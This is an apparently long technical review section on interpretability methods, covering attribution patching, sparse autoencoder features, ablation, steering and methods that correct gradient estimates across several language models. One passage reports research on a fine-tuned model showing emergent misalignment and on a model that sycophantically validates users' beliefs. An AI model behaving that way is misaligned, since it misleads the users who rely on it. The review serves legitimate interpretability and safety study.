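*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, made an early comparison on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The paper contrasted the right answer, "Sacramento", with "Albany", the model's next most likely capital. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a different order.

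Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the Los Angeles feature 162nd, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would probably have missed both. At least 162 features must have been active on the prompt, so two sets of ten chosen at random from the active features would share fewer than one feature on average.

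A second prompt was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, this time on "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The ablation effects therefore depended on the question and not just on the mention of Bryant.

The researchers call the first example somewhat cherry-picked. With other baseline tokens, the top features by both attribution and ablation were sometimes broadly related to trivia questions or places, and may simply make the model continue with a city name. On some other prompts, the top features mainly represented the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps. The two measures found similar features in these cases too, so these caveats concern how informative the features are. But overlap between two top-ten lists is weak evidence that attribution predicts the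 size of an effect, and we can't tell from one prompt how often the lists would overlap on others.

### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied attribution to a whole network. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M and treated each feature and each SAE's error as a node in a graph. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each node affects the model's choice between two verb forms, such as "is" and "are" after "The teacher" or "The teachers".

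The estimates were accurate for most nodes but too small for those in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Effects from these nodes pass through nearly all of the model's nonlinear steps, so the slope is more likely to change along the way. Integrated gradients with ten points made the estimates for these nodes much more accurate, so Marks and colleagues used it in their main experiments.

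To test the selected nodes together, they set everything outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. If $m$ is the average difference in log probability between the two verb forms, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node set to its average. On sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. With neurons instead of features, it took about 1,500 to account for half. In the reverse test, ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes in the otherwise intact model eliminated its performance, while the same result took hundreds of neurons.

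Two details make these results look better than they are. Each SAE error counts as one node although it is a whole vector, and removing the residual stream's errors from the circuit severely reduced its score. Marks and colleagues also scored circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because early nodes respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences. The score therefore excludes some of the layers where the simple estimates were worst.

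They also used the circuits to repair a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. Gender perfectly predicted profession in its training data. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right in 61.9% of cases, and its answers matched gender in 87.4%. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. The ablated features must therefore have included many of those responsible for the bias. However, a person helped select them, and the result would have been the same if attribution had identified the right features but misestimated their effect sizes.

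David's later replication on GPT-2 Small, posted on the forum LessWrong, was less encouraging. The feature with the largest attribution promoted the model's most likely next token on two of five prompts. One top feature promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and another promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Make America Great", however, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words, although the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%. Even on the two successful prompts, most of the features with the strongest edges into the top feature had no clear meaning.

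David concludes that SAEs fitted to one layer at a time can't be combined into a full explanation, and considers cross-layer transcoders more promising. But the test used only five prompts and measured whether a graph makes sense to a reader. A feature can have a large effect on the output, and an accurate attribution, without having a clear meaning. David also attributed the model's loss instead of a difference between two logits, so a feature that affected many tokens at once could rank highly.

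### What correlations across prompts leave undetermined

A common alternative to attribution is to run the model on many prompts and look for features whose activations correlate with a behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that such data generally can't determine what an intervention on a feature will do.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and two prompts give activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) with outputs 2 and 6. The function $2x_1 + t\,x_2$ fits both prompts for every value of $t$, because $x_2$ is 0 in both. If a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding one unit of it changes the output by $1.2 + 0.8t$, which could be any number. No correlation, statistical test or regression on these two prompts can determine $t$, because the data are the same whatever $t$ is. More prompts help only if the direction in which we want to intervene lies in the span of the differences between their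 activations.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared the same task, right answer and length, because otherwise the results would mostly reflect differences in answer and length. No group had more than eleven evaluation prompts, so the differences between their activations spanned at most ten dimensions. For the median feature, over 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside those dimensions. A much larger and more varied set of prompts could cover more of the vector, and the researchers make no claim about how many dimensions all possible prompts would span. With access to the model's weights, we can avoid this problem by computing the gradient.

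### Three reasons why a probe and a gradient disagree

To compare a correlation with an intervention, we need to turn it into a prediction about the intervention. Guo and colleagues did this with a linear probe, a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score. The score is the projection of the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the feature's decoder direction. The slope of the line times the average change that an intervention makes to the score is the probe's prediction, $\rho$. They proved that it differs from the average first-order attribution, $\alpha$, by exactly three terms:

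$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The first term, $s$, arises when the output curves, because a line fitted across prompts then has a different slope from the average of the model's slopes at those prompts. The second, $c$, arises when other parts of the activation rise and fall with the feature's score but the intervention doesn't change them, or when the intervention changes positions that the probe doesn't read. The third, $e$, is the covariance between the slope and the size of the change, which also arises when we average attributions over prompts. It is zero when steering adds the same amount on every prompt.

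Guo and colleagues give an example of each term. The table adds the actual average effect of each intervention.

| Term | Output | Intervention | Probe | First-order | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $x^3$, with $x$ equally often −1 and 1 | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $c$ | The second of two quantities that are always equal | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e$ | $x^2/4$, with $x$ equally often 0 and 2 | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

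In the last row, the probe is right and the first-order estimate is twice the actual effect, because the slope at $x = 2$ is 1 but the average slope between 2 and 0 is 0.5. The theorem explains why the two predictions differ, but we need experiments to find out which is closer to the actual effect.

In the four models Guo and colleagues tested, $s$ and $c$ were each typically 0.4 to 0.9 times as large as the probe's slope. Slopes fitted to so few prompts are also noisy, and noise alone could make them too large. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the probe's true slope equalled the gradient and all the difference came from noise. In that simulation, the gradient was typically 7% to 23% of the fitted slope, depending on the model, well above the 3% to 5% they observed. Noise could, however, explain many of the cases where the slope and the gradient had opposite signs.

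### Predicting the effect of removing one feature

Guo and colleagues ran their main test on single-feature ablations in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. They found the features with FDFI, a discovery method that uses only activations and outputs. They set one feature at a time to zero at every position except the first, left the SAE's error in place and measured the change in the log probability of the right answer. They then compared this change with the gradient's prediction for the same prompt and with the probe's.

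| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe | Correlation of gradient with effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 |

The errors are absolute and measured in standard deviations of the log probability within a task. The sign columns leave out ablations that had no effect.

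The probe's predictions have the correct sign less than half the time because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, where many features are never active, so it predicts that ablating them will have no effect. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all positions, which almost eliminated these zero predictions. They compared these probes with the attributions instead of the measured effects. The signs were opposite in about 16% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and in 34% to 54% on the other three models. Using only the last token therefore explains much of the original probe's poor result, but a probe that uses every position is still unreliable on most of the models.

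The correlations in the last column show that predicting the sign of an effect is a lenient test. On the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted the sign of more than 90% of effects, but the correlation between its estimates and the effects was only about 0.6.

Accuracy also depends on using each prompt's own gradient. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with the average gradient over the other prompts in the group, the mean error rose from 0.026 to 0.054 on GPT-2 and from 0.009 to 0.032 on Llama-3.1-8B.

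Guo and colleagues give an example in which a feature strongly associated with a task has little effect on the output. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI ranked one feature first among 39 candidates for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the first-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the other, but it raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations for the two features, close to the measured changes of 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose the example only from tasks where attribution had found the more influential set of features, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

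### Removing the features that each method selects

Guo and colleagues also compared how well different methods choose features. Each method selected up to ten features per task, mostly using four fifths of the evaluation prompts, and the researchers then ablated each set on the remaining fifth. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than ablating those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. Attribution also beat FDFI in 23 of the 28, but FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B. Attribution's overall advantage over FDFI was small enough that it could depend on which tasks the researchers included.

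Guo and colleagues scored each set by the absolute value of its average effect, which favours attribution. They chose the attribution sets to maximise the absolute value of the summed attributions, so all the features in such a set should push the output in the same direction. The other methods rank features by the strength of their association with the output, so their sets can include features with opposite effects, which partly cancel.

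### Steering is a different test

Ablation removes a feature's contribution on a given input, which tests whether the feature contributed to the model's behaviour there. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction, usually whether or not the feature was active, and can show that the feature is able to produce a behaviour. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, but steering with it can change the output a lot. For example, when Anthropic's researchers set a Claude 3 Sonnet feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that this doesn't mean the model would write such text in normal operation.

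Strong steering also moves activations far from the point where the gradient was computed. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the steepest gradient along its direction also produced the largest response per unit of steering. It did in all 28 cases when the steering step was one standard deviation of the feature's score, in 16 when the step was the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 when it was five times that maximum. Choosing features at random would have given about 3 matches.

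Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to test attributions for whole completions. They first studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and then also misbehaved on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions of the same prompts from this model and selected the 100 features whose attributions differed most between the two kinds of completion. They also studied a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs in an undesirable way, and collected 148 pairs for it.

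For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. They steered with each feature and graded new completions. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the misbehaving model away from the behaviour or the well-behaved one towards it, and the average change was larger.

The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both cases. It is most active on political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

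These results support attribution as a way of finding features to steer with, but they are weaker evidence that the selected features caused the original completions. One selection method compares completions from a single model and the other compares two models, so the use of a gradient isn't the only difference between them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compute attributions on the prompt's tokens, where the activations are the same for both completions in a pair. The difference in attribution therefore comes entirely from the gradients, weighted by how far each feature's activation is from its average. They recommend ranking by gradients alone for steering but didn't include that ranking in the comparison, so we can't tell whether the weighting by activation helped.

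Steering the misbehaving model away from the behaviour comes closer to testing what caused it, because this suppresses a feature in the model that produced the completions. It still differs from ablation, because subtracting a fixed amount can push a feature well below its usual level and changes the model's activations even on tokens where the feature was inactive.

### Important features that disappear when the SAE is retrained

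The tests so far treat the SAE as fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points and finds that, in several models, the features ranked most important in one SAE rarely appear in another.

Different training runs produce dictionaries with different features because of a few extremely large values in the residual stream, called massive activations. In the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction, and many dictionaries can reconstruct such activations equally well.

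Ablating these features can increase the loss a lot without revealing much about the model. In the first section's example, an SAE represented the state (4, 0) as the sum of two features that contributed (2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5). Removing the first leaves (2, −1.5). The second coordinate was 0 only because the two contributions cancelled, so the later layers receive a value of −1.5 that the model never produced. In GPT-2 and three other models, removing only the part of each top feature's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average increase in loss from removing the whole contribution.

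The study ranked features by four measures of importance: the effect of setting a feature to zero, the effect of setting it to its average, gradient times activation, and integrated gradients. It then counted how many of the top 50 features had a close match in an SAE from another training run. Two features matched if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the percentage of top features with a match for five of the nine models.

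| Model | Set to zero | Set to average | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 | 58.1 |

The integrated gradients for Gemma-2-9B did not fully converge, so that figure is less certain.

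In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, a randomly chosen feature is far more likely to recur than one from the top 50, whichever measure we use. We would not have seen this problem even if attribution had matched ablation perfectly, because the ablation effects themselves largely depend on how a particular SAE happened to divide up the signal.

The Gemma models show a different pattern. The table doesn't compare the four rankings with one another, but its figures for Gemma-2-9B imply that the top 50 features by zero ablation and the top 50 by gradient times activation have at most about 12 features in common. About 46 of the top 50 by zero ablation have a match in another SAE and 4 don't, while only about 8 of the top 50 by gradient times activation have a match. A feature on both lists must be one of those 4 without a match or one of those 8 with one.

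This disagreement could arise even if the linear approximation were exact, because the gradient measure sums absolute values over tokens, whereas ablation measures the net change in average loss, in which helpful and harmful effects cancel.

Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, largely solves the problem for ablation. In every model, at least 73% of the top 50 features by zero ablation then had a match. The gradient ranking for Gemma-2-9B improved less, from 16% to 46.5%. The improvement for ablation also depends on the replacement value. When the study replaced a feature's activation with another of its own nonzero values instead of zero, the proportion of matches rose to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

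Guo and colleagues may have avoided part of this problem by leaving the first position unchanged, since massive activations often occur there. Excluding that position lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A final experiment tested whether the top-ranked features are useful for editing a model. The study selected five of each model's top 50 features and replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had been switched between singular and plural. An edit counted as successful if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and a control edit, taken from a sentence where only another noun had changed, did not. No edit succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B with the original ranking, which used zero ablation. Excluding features aligned with the dominant direction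 raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively, even though the features that took their place had much smaller ablation effects.

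## Measured errors across models and methods that reduce them

A model's attention heads and neurons are fixed, unlike SAE features, which change from one training run to the next. Researchers can therefore use heads and neurons to measure the gap between attribution patching and activation patching without first choosing an SAE dictionary. This gap ranges from a few per cent to more than half of the effect, and the methods that reduce it vary widely in how much compute they need.

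### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared the two methods in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used the log probability of the correct next token as the output. For prompts like the one about John and Mary, they patched in activations from a prompt with the names swapped. For factual prompts, they patched in activations from a copy of the prompt with one token replaced by a random one.

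Their main measure is the top-5 relative error. They take the five heads with the largest patching effects, average the absolute errors of the five estimates, and divide by the range of the measured effects. If the effects span 2 units and the five estimates are off by 0.36 on average, the error is 18%.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
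|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

Integrated gradients would have taken too long on Llama-3.1-8B.

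Across all heads, the median error was 4% to 7% of the head's own effect, which is smaller than the error for the top five heads. The two measures have different denominators, but Zhang and Wang also found that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose activations change a lot between the prompts.

The error also varies between kinds of component, depending on how much they change. For the whole residual stream, which changes far more than any single head's output, the median error was 42% to 45%. SAE features change much less. Zhang and Wang split GPT-2 Small's residual stream into features at two layers and patched about 2,500 features per layer on the name prompts. Before any correction, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.9999 and 0.9996.

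Those correlations are nearly perfect, but a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, and the test covers one small model and one task. In their ablations, Guo and colleagues found a much lower correlation on the two Gemma models.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which attribution patching leaves out. If patching changes a component's activation by $\delta$, this term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of the output $y$.

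We compute the gradient, take its dot product with $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiate that number. The result is the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, and its dot product with $\delta$ gives the term we want without computing the whole matrix $H$. This takes one extra backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the correction took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and compute a new slope and curvature at the start of each. This takes $2K$ backward passes, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

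We can try these methods on the sigmoid from an earlier section. Changing its input from 6 to 0 lowers the output by 0.498.

| Method | Estimated drop |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.015 |
| One-step correction | 0.059 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, 3 | 0.271 |
| Five-step correction | 0.488 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 0.498 |

One step hardly helps because the curvature at 6 is almost as small as the slope. With five steps, the later steps start where the sigmoid is steep.

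Applying the correction in a single step can also make the estimate worse. If the sigmoid's input rises from 1.5 to 7.5, the output rises by 0.18, while the first-order estimate is 0.89. The correction adds a quadratic term that matches the sigmoid's downward curvature at 1.5. The sigmoid soon flattens but the quadratic term keeps falling, so the corrected estimate is −0.81.

For Pythia-410M on the name prompts, one correction step more than doubles the error, from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang again attribute this to the activations changing so much that one step overshoots. Five steps reduce the error to 18.03%, only a little better than no correction.

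The second-order correction also doesn't account for corners in an activation function. A ReLU has no curvature on either side of its threshold, so the second-order term is zero even when the change crosses the threshold and the first-order estimate is badly wrong. GELU and softmax are smooth, but the encoders of SAEs and transcoders often have such corners, and Zhang and Wang leave the resulting errors to future work. Taking several steps helps here too, because some of the gradients are then computed beyond the corner.

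### A head that attribution patching nearly missed

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small (L4H11) belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name prompts. Activation patching measures its effect as 0.765, the 7th largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 heads by that estimate would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

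To find such cases, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla y|}.$$

A score near 0 means correcting for curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the original estimate. For L4H11, the score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32.

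On heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a score cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The score also uses the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so computing the score already provides the correction. The score is more useful for choosing which components need several steps or an exact measurement.

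The correction matters most for heads near a cutoff. On the GPT-2 name prompts, the top ten heads by attribution patching included 8 of the true top ten, and the corrected list included 9. For the top 20, the correction raised the overlap from 19 heads to all 20. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, because most have small effects and were already roughly in place.

### Where the curvature lies

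Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that the error comes mostly from curvature in the whole network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. This is true by construction for a head's output, because it enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix.

The claim is less obvious for a neuron's input $z$, which goes straight into the neuron's activation function $g$. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the model's output with respect to $z$ against the activation function's own curvature, $g''(z)$. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large in the three models, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using $\tfrac{1}{2} g''(z)\,\delta^2$ as the correction gave errors above 750%.

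But this comparison leaves out a factor. If $n = g(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 y}{dz^2} = \frac{dy}{dn}\, g''(z) + \frac{d^2 y}{dn^2}\, g'(z)^2.$$

We have to multiply the neuron's own curvature by $dy/dn$, which differs greatly between neurons, to get its effect on the model's output. Without this factor, we would expect a poor match even if the neuron's own curvature caused the whole error.

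Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the activation function causes a large part of the error for neurons' inputs. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for neurons' inputs and 6.2% for their outputs. Patching either one has the same effect on the model, so the extra error must come from the activation function. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, only the activation function and the final normalisation separate a neuron's input from the logits, and the error there was still 33.3% for a single logit.

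In Pythia-2.8B, the median error of estimates at the neurons' inputs is 15.6% after a one-step correction. Attributing to the neurons' outputs instead, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives a median error of 6.2% without the correction and takes no extra compute. The remaining error for outputs, as for heads, comes from later layers, but it is already small, and one correction step lowered it only to 6.1%.

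### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients needs no second derivatives. It approximates the integral in the formula for the exact change,

$$y(a + \delta) - y(a) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla y(a + t\,\delta)\, dt,$$

by averaging the gradient over several points between $a$ and $a + \delta$.

If we can compute the gradient at only one point, the midpoint is a better choice than either end. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the midpoint gradient estimates the effect of patching a whole state with a third-order error. Curvature makes the slope higher than at the midpoint on one half of the line and lower on the other, and these differences cancel to second order. The midpoint estimate is exact for any quadratic function, but on the sigmoid it was 0.271 when the true effect was 0.498.

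Integrated gradients requires a lot of compute mainly because it treats each component separately. To estimate the effect of one head, we move only that head's output along the line and leave the others at their original values. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one GPU, while one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours on their larger models. With the same number of backward passes, five-step correction and integrated gradients performed about equally well on seven of nine tasks, and five-step correction was slightly better on the other two.

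With enough points, integrated gradients must converge to the exact effect, but on the Pythia-410M name prompts its error rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35. On the factual prompts for Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and five-step correction both had errors of about 41%, within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Both methods should converge to the measured effect, so if they agree with each other but not with the measurement, something other than curvature probably causes the remaining error. The estimates may be for a slightly different intervention than the one measured.

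Moving all components along their lines at once takes much less compute, since ten points need ten backward passes however many components there are. But it computes a different quantity. Suppose both inputs to the earlier functions move together from $a = b = 1$ to 0. For $\min(1,\, a + b)$, each input gets a credit of 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect. For $a \cdot b$, each also gets 0.5, although removing either one lowers the output by 1. The credits sum exactly to the output, which the first-order attributions did not, but they no longer predict the effect of removing one input.

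### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to repair two specific failures of attribution patching, saturated attention and the cancellation of direct and indirect effects.

One method for attention replaces the slope of the softmax with an exact calculation. It inserts the new query or key, recomputes the attention weights, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the Aunt Sally example with an attention score of 6, first-order attribution assigned the aunt's-name feature an effect of 0.07, although removing the feature lowered the logit by 2.49. When the softmax is recomputed without the feature, the weight on "Sally" falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope of the logit with respect to that weight is 5, so the estimate is 5 × 0.498 = 2.49. The estimate is exact here because the softmax is the only nonlinear step. Recalculating the weights for all of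 a model's queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

To reduce errors from cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the earlier cancellation example, the estimates of 10 for the direct effect and −9.9 for the indirect effect summed to 0.1, while the true effect was 1. Suppose this happens to a neuron in a 12-layer model, and the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. Blocking that later layer gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers gives 0.1. These sum to 11, and AtP* divides by one less than the number of layers, which gives 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the neuron no longer looks negligible. The method requires one backward pass per layer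 and loses the effect's sign.

Kramár and colleagues judged methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in random groups, and the attention fix usually improved it further. The repeated backward passes sometimes found important neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low, but they often took more computation than they saved.

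They also check for effects that the ranking still misses. After setting aside the top-ranked components, they patch random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large a missed effect could be. The limit relies on the effects of components in a subset roughly adding up.

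In Zhang and Wang's own implementation, AtP* reduced the error in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9% for heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons' inputs. One-step correction reduced the error to 1.0% for heads and 11.7% for neurons' inputs.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

The methods so far correct each estimate using the model's derivatives. Guided-AP, introduced by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates.

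On a single prompt, many neurons' errors have the same sign. Guided-AP therefore patches a sample of 64 neurons in a layer, drawn evenly from those with small, medium and large estimates, and adds their median error to the estimates for all the unpatched neurons. It then patches the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates and uses their exact effects. In Gemma-2-9B, it patches 256 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in total.

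Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% on name prompts, 26% on factual prompts and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with spending the same running time verifying only the neurons with the largest estimates. The improvement was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks.

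They also timed the other methods on Gemma-2-9B. The table shows results for the name prompts. The error is the sum of all absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of all absolute effects, so these percentages are not comparable with the top-5 errors above.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Verifying the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
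| Verifying the largest AtP* estimates | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One-step correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The derivative-based methods each corrected only 256 neurons. Their errors are close to the error left after verifying the largest estimates exactly, so they seem to work well on the neurons they correct. Most of the remaining error comes from the thousands of neurons they don't correct, which Guided-AP shifts all at once.

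The timings also show that second-order correction doesn't always save time, since five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. A single Hessian-vector product can cover every component, but it mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. Isolating a component's own term requires a separate product for that component.

Guided-AP adds little if we only want to know which components matter most. The ten neurons with the largest effects were almost always on the list whether or not the researchers corrected the other estimates.

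### Errors that recur across prompts

Researchers often need a component's average effect over a set of prompts for one task. Averaging doesn't remove errors in a component's attribution that recur from prompt to prompt, as they often do. Because these errors recur, researchers can use earlier prompts to learn how to correct them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a correction for attribution patching on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected attribution patching, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads.

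Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates. The estimates' errors vary less across prompts than the effects do, so a few measurements give a more accurate average of the errors than of the effects.

The correction can also increase the error, because it improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On the name prompts, it raised the error for Qwen2.5 by 52%, and on subject-verb agreement it gave no clear gain. A likely reason is that Guided-AP measures heads on the prompts where their estimates are large, and a head's errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction did help, Zhang and colleagues project that an analysis would need about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computation used by the measurements.

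### Changing the backward pass

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, and relevance patching (RelP) both leave the model's forward pass unchanged and replace some derivatives in the backward pass. Each method needs one backward pass to cover all components.

When computing gradients, GIM holds normalisation scales fixed, halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and recomputes each attention softmax with all scores divided by 2. The division is meant for redundant attention scores, where the ordinary gradient nearly vanishes. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and only the first two positions contributed to the logit. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the weights to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.19. Ignoring a constant factor, the slope for the first position's score is the product of the first and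 third weights, so it rises from 0.045 to 0.077.

RelP computes the gradient of the linearised network from an earlier section, in which attention weights, normalisation scales and gates are fixed, and also halves the gradient at products. It then multiplies the result by the difference between two prompts' activations. Unlike GIM, it assigns no attribution to the queries and keys that determine where a head attends.

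GELU and the similar function SiLU both output 0 for an input of 0, so the gate $g(u)/u$ is exactly the average slope between 0 and $u$. This is why a fixed gate can work better than the slope at $u$. When one neuron's input falls to zero, a fixed gate gives the same result as integrated gradients without the extra backward passes. It is only an approximation for other replacement values or when later layers respond nonlinearly.

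Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the subject-verb agreement sentences from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when about 200 neurons were left intact and all others were set to their average, and lost nearly all of that preference when only those 200 were set to their average. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and needed more neurons for the same result.

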